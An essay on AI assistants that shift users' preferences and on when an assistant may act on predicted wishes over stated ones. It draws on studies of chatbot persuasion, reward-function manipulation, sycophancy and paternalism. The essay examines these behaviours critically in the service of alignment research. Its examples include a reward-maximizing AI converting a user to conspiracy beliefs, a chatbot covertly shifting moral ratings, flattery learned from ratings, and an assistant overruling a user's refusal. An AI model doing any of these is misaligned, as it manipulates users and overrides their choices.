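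Compared with the people who only read the summary, those who chatted gave more priority to personal values over social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points depending on the chatbot. These are small to medium effects (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. How much people liked or trusted the chatbot didn't predict how much their priorities changed.

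A shift that fades within half an hour won't turn Ruth into a different person, but she might make a decision before it fades. The shift could also distort the assistant's evidence. If the assistant ends a chat about work by asking Ruth what she wants and saves her answer, it may be recording its own influence as a fact about her. The experiment included only one conversation per person, so it can't show whether the effects of daily conversations accumulate.

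The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral eight actions were from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. Participants then discussed four of the actions with a chatbot for five minutes each. The chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, participants chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.

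| Average rating of immorality | Before the chat | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants didn't notice the persuasion.

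The chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, which is a weakness in the design. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so people tend to give less extreme answers when they rate the same thing again, even without a chatbot. This drift could also grow over two weeks as people forget their first answers. The neutral group wouldn't show it, because its average was near the middle from the start. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a larger study that randomly chose which way the chatbot pushed would be more convincing.

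Ruth's assistant falls somewhere between the two experiments. Its forecast of where she will end up guides its help, though it isn't trying to win an argument.

### When an AI can change its own target

Most methods for training AI to follow people's preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a standard model in which an AI's actions lead from one situation to the next and a single reward function scores each step. They add the person's "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person from one to another. So we have to decide which reward function to use before we can say which behavior is best.

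In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now scores being shown them at −100, but as a believer he would score each further dose at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, an AI that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they happen would convert him, because over three steps it would get −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues also proved more generally that if a change in someone's preferences would permanently raise their average reward, an AI that maximizes this sum will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead.

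The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and later loves to play. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story this way can make the influence seem desirable while the mathematics stays the same. A formula that contains only the scores therefore can't distinguish the two cases.

Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. If he became one, he would hate the life. Carroll and colleagues use cases like these to compare eight notions of alignment:

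| Notion | Who or what sets the standard | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans three steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob is already a believer, the AI keeps him one; it also pushes Derek into a life he hates |
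| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI still pushes Derek, and it gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | The AI can often do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | The person's immediate reaction | The AI offers clickbait, which gets clicks now and costs trust later |
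| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and the AI may still push Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may be worse off than without the AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

They compare the usual way of training language models to optimizing final reward, because people rate an answer after it has already influenced them. This may partly explain why such models learn to flatter.

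Carroll and colleagues classify CEV as a privileged reward. This has an advantage for Ruth, because an assistant that serves a fixed idealized Ruth can't improve its score by making the actual Ruth easier to please. But the assistant has only an estimate of that idealized self, based on what Ruth says and does. If it keeps updating the estimate from conversations it has influenced, its standard will shift along with her, and if it never updates the estimate, it will keep using what it believed about her at 31.

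ParetoUD is the safest of the eight, but it would still let the assistant help in some ways. An ambitious Ruth and a Ruth devoted to singing would both welcome a warning that a client is a fraud. It would rule out most advice about her career, though, because some possible Ruth would object. Doing nothing has drawbacks too. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values, but should also avoid preventing legitimate ones.

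### Judging from the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that assistants will change people, but try to limit how. They describe preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. Ruth might want to go home tonight, aim to win her case, think of herself as a musician, and value loyalty. Under their proposal, an assistant should try to improve her well-being, as best it can estimate it, but only in ways that meet five constraints.

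One constraint, reflective endorsement, concerns approval over time. Kanwal and Tran write τ for everything that happens during the interaction and θ_T for the person's preferences at its end, time T. They then require

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged by those final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. D is high if she would prefer some readily available change to the path she took.

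Suppose the assistant could lead Ruth down either of two paths. On the first, it encourages her at work, and at 40 she is a partner who thinks of the choir as a pleasant hobby she outgrew. On the second, it encourages her singing, and at 40 she works four days a week for a small charity, conducts the choir, and is relieved to have escaped the firm. Neither version of Ruth regrets anything, so D is 0 on both paths. Each would be dismayed by the other's life, but the formula leaves that out, so the assistant can't use it to choose between the paths.

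There may also be a third path, where the assistant helps with whatever Ruth asks and otherwise leaves her alone. At 40 she does some of both and sometimes wonders whether she should have committed to one. If D is 3 on this path and the limit is 2, the constraint rules it out and allows the other two, even though this may be the path where the assistant has influenced Ruth's judgment least.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the time at which the person judges, and mention alternatives such as requiring approval over a longer period. That would catch a change she soon regrets, but both contented Ruths could stay contented for decades. The other four constraints help in different ways:

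- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers. The partner and the conductor both have wants, goals and ideals that fit together, so both pass. The Ruth who is still torn does worst again.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast the assistant moves her preferences away from a baseline, such as what they would have been with minimal intervention.
- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the assistant to make her factual beliefs less accurate on average, where those beliefs affect her preferences. It would rule out telling her falsely that the choir doesn't miss her, but the assistant could encourage either life with true statements.
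- **Empowerment** tells the assistant to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. This counts against quitting the firm early if it wouldn't take her back, but it can't say which option she should finally take.

Bounded influence is the most useful of these, because it can stop the assistant from taking her far down either path. Suppose her priorities lie on a scale from 0 (all choir) to 10 (all career), and she would stay at 5 without the assistant. If the career path takes her to 9 and the choir path takes her to 1, both move her by 4, so a tight limit blocks both and a loose one allows both. But if bonuses and ambitious colleagues would have moved her to 7 without the assistant, the career path ends only 2 from that baseline and the choir path ends 6 from it. The constraint then favors her career, because it limits the assistant's influence on her but not the firm's.

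Kanwal and Tran say that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. They also leave open what the limits should be and how to measure preferences, and say that these choices involve value judgments.

### What separates learning from manipulation?

Carlsmith's novel, which turns altruists into egoists without any falsehood or logical error, is a good test for rules about influence. Suppose Ruth gives a tenth of her income to charity. Her assistant knows that the novel would probably make her stop, but also that she would enjoy the book and never regret reading it.

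Requiring her approval beforehand would protect her, since she would probably say no. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, favor such a rule. Meta-preferences are essentially second-order desires. For example, one of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so a system that changed this taste would be helping its user. They suggest that a system that could predict its effects could ask users before showing them something, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

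Ashton and Franklin point out that the system could get around this rule by changing the meta-preferences first. If months of podcasts about self-reliance made Ruth wish she were less soft-hearted, she might then agree to read the novel. Like any rule that relies on present values, prior approval can also block improvements. Someone who despises foreigners might refuse a novel that would cure him of his contempt, and we wouldn't usually call that novel manipulative.

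The person's approval afterwards is too easy a test to pass, just as it was for extrapolation procedures. For example, after becoming an egoist, Ruth would be glad she had read the book.

The novel also passes a test of truthfulness. Lying to Ruth would usually be wrong, but an assistant can steer her without lying by choosing which truths to mention. It could tell her only about lawyers who loved becoming partners, or only about those who burned out. List's results suggest it could also steer her by choosing the order in which she considers truths.

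Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, discuss another reason to object to some influences. On one view, subliminal techniques are wrong because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. Praise that works only while Ruth doesn't know its purpose would fail this test. The novel might pass, since a reader can know what it does to people and still find it convincing. But knowing how an influence works isn't enough to make it acceptable. Ashton and Franklin think people can be manipulated even when they understand the method, as gamblers may understand a slot machine and keep playing.

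The remaining test is whether the same method would have worked for any message. The novel passes, because it persuades by what it says. Teng's chatbot does badly, because it seems to have moved people toward both strictness and leniency. This test is too strict as a definition of manipulation, since Ruth can argue either side of a case in court without brainwashing the judge. It is more useful as a check on the assistant's evidence. If the assistant could just as easily have talked her into a life of music, her wish to be a partner is weak evidence of what she would have wanted without its influence.

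None of these tests settles whether the assistant may recommend the novel, but they suggest what it should ask Ruth. Franklin and colleagues argue that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. At 31, Ruth can't predict what she will want at 40, but she can tell the assistant which kinds of influence she accepts. She might welcome arguments, unfamiliar books and a month's trial of a different job, but not praise designed to keep her at the office. If she welcomes unfamiliar books, the assistant could mention the novel, as long as it also tells her that many of its readers become less generous.

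The assistant should ask her about these rules before it starts advising her on the subject, and not right after a long conversation about work. She should be free to change them later. When she does, the assistant can show her what she wrote at the start, so she can see how much she has changed and judge whether she likes how it happened.

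## When may an assistant act on what you would want instead of what you say?

Ruth can tell her assistant which kinds of influence she accepts, but it will still sometimes think she is asking for the wrong thing. Suppose she asks it to turn down a client dinner, but it expects she would want to go if she thought about it more. It could turn the dinner down, argue with her first, or accept on her behalf. Yudkowsky thought that a friend in this position should go no further than arguing.

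### The rule for helping a friend

His rule is that a helpful person shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. In an Arbital example well inside that limit, a friend asks you for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the refrigerator, so you bring lemonade. If you guessed wrong, the friend will tell you, and the mistake wastes a minute.

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for stopping there. People don't extrapolate one another reliably, and evolution has given them too strong an urge to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". The urge also makes their guesses worse, since someone who wants to interfere can easily believe the other person would thank them. So if Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.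 Yudkowsky notes that society recognizes some dangerous exceptions, such as parents and children.

But Fred has to hear the argument. Suppose he won't consider that the diamond might be in box B or discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition muddled in this case, and neither box will please him until he is willing to think about it.

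Yudkowsky didn't apply the same rule to very powerful machines. He imagines giving Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway once Fred orders it to stop arguing. He doesn't think this would help Fred, and he sees little moral difference between killing Fred with a genie bottle and killing him with a bullet. He says only that "different precautions apply" to genies and humans. One reason is probably that Fred can recover from most bad help from a friend, but may not survive a bad wish. Another is probably that a superintelligence might predict him far better than a friend could, and needn't share the human urge to meddle.

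A present-day assistant's ability to extrapolate is much closer to the friend's than to the genie's. Blair's systems, which used an older model, misjudged about a third of cases even after a reflective conversation. An assistant has no evolved urge to meddle, but its developer may profit from some kinds of meddling. Like the genie, it can empty a bank account in seconds. That power is a reason to pause before carrying out some requests, but it doesn't give the assistant the knowledge to substitute different ones.

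Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* reaches a similar conclusion. It ranks AI systems by how much they use a model of the user. A system at one of the higher levels notices when a further fact might change the user's mind. Unless we trust its model a lot, such a system should warn the user rather than just do what it thinks they would have said. Arbital also describes a "Valley of Dangerous Complacency", where a system is right so often that people stop checking it. An assistant that takes 20 actions a day makes a mistake about every five days if it is right 99% of the time, and one mistake in more than 13,000 years if it is right 99.999999% of the time.

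### Berlin's objection

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin explained how talk of a person's real wishes can end in tyranny. It starts with the harmless idea of being your own master. People notice that one part of them plans and another gives in to impulse, and they come to think of the planning part as their real self. Someone else can then claim to know what that real self wants. Eventually a church or a state claims to be everyone's real self and says that people become free by obeying it.

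Berlin accepts that other people sometimes know better than we do what is good for us, and that coercing someone for their own good may occasionally benefit them and leave them freer. But he calls it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that the person has actually chosen what they would choose if they were wiser. A ruler who believes this can bully and torture people in the name of their real selves, and dismiss their protests as coming from a self that doesn't count.

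Ruth's assistant could wrong her by accepting the dinner invitation, however it explains the decision. If it tells her, "I overruled you because I think you'll be glad," she knows what it has done and can object. If it tells her that it has done what she really wanted, it has still overruled her, and it also denies that there is anything to object to.

The best reply is that extrapolated volition doesn't need the impersonation. "Ruth would want to go if she thought about it" is a prediction, and someone can make it without claiming that she has decided to go. Yudkowsky distinguishes a person's decision from their volition. He says that even humanity's CEV would have "no moral authority", and that he would feel no obligation to change his opinions to match it.

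But Yudkowsky's vocabulary makes the mistake easy, because he introduces volition as a sense in which Fred already wants box B. That is harmless in Fred's case, since he would confirm it as soon as he saw the diamond. As the distance grows, the actual person is less likely to ever confirm the claim, and everyone has to take the extrapolator's word for it. Berlin's objection therefore supports the limit Yudkowsky sets for friends. Interference may still be justified, but anyone who interferes has to defend it as interference rather than as something the person already wants.

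### Binding yourself in advance

Sometimes a person asks in advance for the assistant to overrule them. Suppose Victor, who gambles online, tells his assistant on Sunday afternoon to lock his betting account after ten at night and to refuse if he asks to unlock it. At eleven on Thursday night, he asks. If the assistant refuses, it is following an instruction Victor gave because he foresaw this request, so it doesn't need to appeal to what an idealized Victor would want.

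But what Victor wants on Thursday is just as real, and he may say that he has heard the argument and still disagrees. The assistant has reason to follow Sunday's instruction because he gave it for exactly this situation and waiting until morning does him little harm. That reason would be much weaker if the lock lasted ten years, since he might be a very different person by then. A sensible arrangement would let him cancel the lock at any time, with a day's delay. He would lose one night's betting if he had really changed his mind, and a mere craving would probably pass in that time. The assistant should still release the money in the account if he needs it for a taxi to the hospital, because he didn't set the lock to prevent that.

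It is less clear how many people want help of this kind. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) describes asking about 200 people online whether they had a self-control issue, and 70% agreed that they did. But Sunstein began the question by telling them that many people believe they have such an issue, which may have encouraged them to agree. Those who agreed also may not want a machine to enforce the solution.

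People can also hand over choices in advance because they don't want to make them. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* points out that some people choose not to choose, and will pay others to choose for them. If Victor tells his assistant to hire any plumber who charges under $200 and not to bother him about it, an assistant that keeps asking which one he prefers is overriding his actual wish.

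### Better off, as judged by whom?

Nudges, such as reminders, warnings and default options, steer people but leave them free to choose otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler developed the test that a nudge should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets the driver pick the destination. In one of his examples, Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but sometimes forgets. His doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad to get them.

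Luke would approve of the reminders whenever we asked him. In other cases, the answer depends on whether we ask before or after the nudge. Jonathan likes talking on his phone while he drives, until some vivid warnings persuade him to stop. He wouldn't have asked for the warnings, but afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would talk on the phone while driving. Mary has no settled view about health insurance. She would be happy with either a cheap plan with limited cover or an expensive plan with better cover if it were the default, so whoever sets the default can't use her approval to choose between them.

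Sunstein admits that in cases like Mary's the test only rules out options that people would dislike afterwards. To choose among the rest, he suggests asking directly how each would affect people's welfare, or looking at what informed people choose for themselves. An assistant could easily tell Mary what people of her age and income chose after comparing the plans. That would help her, though it is evidence about them, not about what she would have chosen.

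It also matters whether we ask the actual person or a better informed one. The economist Robert Sugden (2017) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the test, and that their book would have been less persuasive if they had kept to either one. By Sunstein's account, the first covers people who know they have a self-control problem, which Sugden thinks is a narrow range of cases. The second appeals to the preferences people would have without their errors, and Sugden calls this straightforwardly paternalistic. Sunstein accepts the label, but says the test was meant to discipline paternalism, not to avoid it.

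Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudge may pass the test only because it changes the person's values. For example, an assistant might nudge Helen into having a child, and motherhood might then give her the values by which the nudge passes.

One way to handle this is to require more approval for stronger interventions. Jonathan approves of the warnings only afterwards, but they seem acceptable because he could have ignored them. Accepting the dinner for Ruth is a stronger intervention, so her approval afterwards isn't enough, and she has already said no. Victor's lock is stronger still, but he asked for it, and he will probably be glad of it in the morning.

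Sunstein's *Liberal AI* (2026) argues that AI "choice engines" can preserve people's autonomy while making up for their biases and missing information. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger of such an engine is that it works. This objection has some merit, because after an assistant has chosen well for someone fifty times, that person is still free to reject its next suggestion but is much less likely to look at it closely.

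### Why a warning needs less certainty

In Yudkowsky's cheesecake example, an uncertain wish counts more against an action than for it. Ruling out one bad outcome requires less influence over the future than steering toward one particular good outcome, so it should also require less agreement. He wanted his procedure to be "conservative about saying 'yes'" and to listen carefully for "no". He later left these rules out of the starting procedure so that they couldn't get in the way of improving it. That concern applies less to an assistant, because its user can change its settings in a minute.

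A simple calculation shows why an assistant should treat warnings and actions differently. Suppose it thinks that the traveler who asked for a flight would prefer the train if she knew about the strike. Changing her booking would gain her 100 if it is right and cost her 100 if it is wrong. Interrupting her to ask costs her 2 in time and annoyance. If *p* is the chance that it is right, and we count booking the flight as 0, then:

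- Switching to the train without asking is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*).
- Telling her about the strike and doing what she then says is worth 100*p* − 2.

The assistant should therefore obey if *p* is below 2%, switch without asking if *p* is above 98%, and otherwise tell her and let her decide.

The calculation assumes that she is available and will answer correctly once she knows. It also ignores how each warning affects whether she reads the next. If the assistant interrupted her every time it saw a 3% chance of a mistake, 97 of every 100 warnings would be pointless, and she would soon stop reading them. So the threshold for a warning should be well above 2%, though still far below the threshold for acting.

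Yudkowsky's "no" would stop an action, whereas a warning leaves the decision to the user. Blocking a request can do as much harm as carrying out the wrong one. If an assistant holds back a rent payment because it suspects the user would regret paying, the user may face eviction.

### Matching the response to the prediction

An assistant has several options between obeying and overriding. It can inform the user of something and then carry out the request, or ask and wait for an answer. It can suggest a default, which means preparing the option the user would probably want and going ahead unless they object by a stated time. It can also decline to help, which leaves the user free to act without it. Yudkowsky's measures of distance and spread, together with how easily the user could undo the result, suggest when to use each:

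| The assistant's prediction | If the result is easy to undo | If the result is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The user would still want what they asked for | Do as told | Do as told |
| Short distance and low spread | Suggest a default | Ask, and decline if the loss would be grave and the user won't consider the facts |
| Short distance and high spread, or medium distance | Inform, then do as told | Ask |
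| Long distance | Do as told | Inform, then do as told |

In the last row, distant wishes have less power to stop an action than Yudkowsky would give them. But if today's assistant predicts a wish that its user can't understand at all, the prediction is probably a mistake. The assistant can mention its doubt once and then do as the user says.

In the first request, the user asks for her usual hotel for a conference that has moved to another city. She would agree to a change as soon as she heard about the move, and nearly every version of her would want to stay near the conference. The assistant can reserve a refundable room near the new venue and give her until the evening to object. If no refundable room is available, it should ask first.

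In the second case, a user quarrels with her manager and at eleven at night tells her assistant to send a letter of resignation. The assistant predicts what she would want after a week's thought, and in about half of its predictions she resigns. The spread is high and she may not get the job back, so the assistant should ask whether to send the letter now or at nine the next morning, and mention that she will lose her bonus if she leaves before March. If she says she knows about the bonus and wants the letter sent now, the assistant should send it.

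The third user asks his assistant to move $20,000 to a "safe account" because a man who says he is from the bank has told him to hurry. Almost any version of him who knew the caller was a thief would refuse, and if he sends the money it will be gone within minutes. The assistant explains this and asks whether he still wants to go ahead. If he replies that the caller warned him the assistant would try to interfere, and orders it to send the money, the assistant should decline.

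Declining is consistent with the rule that Fred's disagreement settles the matter, because this user, like the Fred who won't think about box B, hasn't considered the argument. The rule also concerns what someone may do in Fred's name. The assistant is only refusing to move the user's money, not claiming that he has secretly chosen to keep it where it is, and he can still call the bank. Freezing his account would go much further and would require his permission in advance or some legal authority.

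### Which advisers people would let act

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026), Park, Varadarajan and colleagues studied how much people would let an AI do for them. They first gave 121 people in the US and the UK a questionnaire about their values. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. If someone's questionnaire answers put caring for others above achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision that person's values favored.

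For such a person, one adviser recommended going to the party because it would show that they cared about their friend. This advice matched both the person's values and the favored decision. A second adviser also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. The third appealed to the friendship but recommended staying home, arguing that caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

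When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar dilemma, they picked the one that matched only their values 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31%, and the one that matched only their decision 29%. Perhaps people already know the argument for what they are inclined to do, and want to hear a case against it based on their own values.

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing how the advisers would handle them. Among those who picked an adviser, preference shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the one that shared only their reasons toward the one that matched them on both counts, which left no adviser clearly ahead.

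They could also refuse to use any adviser, and did so more often as the adviser's role grew:

| Role of the adviser | Choices that refused every adviser |
|---|---|
| Consult it | 12% |
| Let it draft a message to review | 27% |
| Let it act | 38% |

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most useful because both used the same six tasks, such as handling an apology or screening job candidates, while the drafting tasks were different. People who ranked one value more clearly over another were also warier of drafts. The third of participants with the clearest ranking refused drafts 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. So an assistant may have the most information about the values of the people who least want it to write for them.

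The study can't show that people want advisers to disagree with them, because Park and colleagues used the questionnaire to infer which decision each participant favored. Someone who generally puts friends first might still think that this presentation matters more than this party. The adviser that supposedly disagreed would then have recommended what that person wanted to do. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants couldn't question the advisers or correct them. Some participants might change their minds about letting an assistant act after months of good experience with one, or after a single embarrassing message.

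### Predicting reflection or helping with it

An assistant that expects its user to change their mind after more thought can act on that prediction or help them do the thinking. Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar contrast in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*. Their 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed a portfolio of funds for a fictional, rather cautious 40-year-old in a simulated market. In one round, an assistant recommended funds to buy or sell. In another, participants wrote down their plan and their reasons, and a second assistant added comments pointing out risks and gaps.

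| | Recommended funds | Commented on the user's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the round | 9 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Felt confident in their decisions | 86% | 67% |
| Were satisfied after seeing the results | 43% | 67% |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

When an assistant gave recommendations, many people felt confident and were then disappointed. One participant said he had followed the recommendations without thinking much about them. People's confidence was a better guide to how satisfied they would be when a second assistant commented on their own reasoning instead. But some found writing out their reasons tedious, and others looked through the comments for confirmation of what they already believed. The second assistant seemed to help most when people were still making up their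 minds.

With only 21 people, the differences could easily be due to chance, and Reicherts and colleagues didn't test for that. Satisfaction also depended on prices the researchers had invented. The first assistant recommended investments for a fictional client, which is different from predicting what a user would conclude about their own life.

Still, the experiment illustrates an advantage of helping people reflect. The user reaches the conclusion themselves and can correct the assistant, so nobody has to speak for an idealized version of them. Reflection takes longer, though, and the assistant's questions can steer the answer. Prediction is better suited to small decisions, and to urgent ones when the assistant can't reach the user. If a traveler's flight is canceled while she is asleep and only one refundable seat is left on the next one, her assistant should reserve it.

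Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence running humanity's CEV shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, because people need to invent their own philosophies. An assistant's predictions are much less reliable, so it has more reason to explain them, and its user is much better able to argue back. The assistant can also use its predictions to decide what to bring up. If it expects that Ruth would go to the dinner once she knew the client was about to choose a new law firm, it can tell her about the client's plans and ask whether she still wants to decline.
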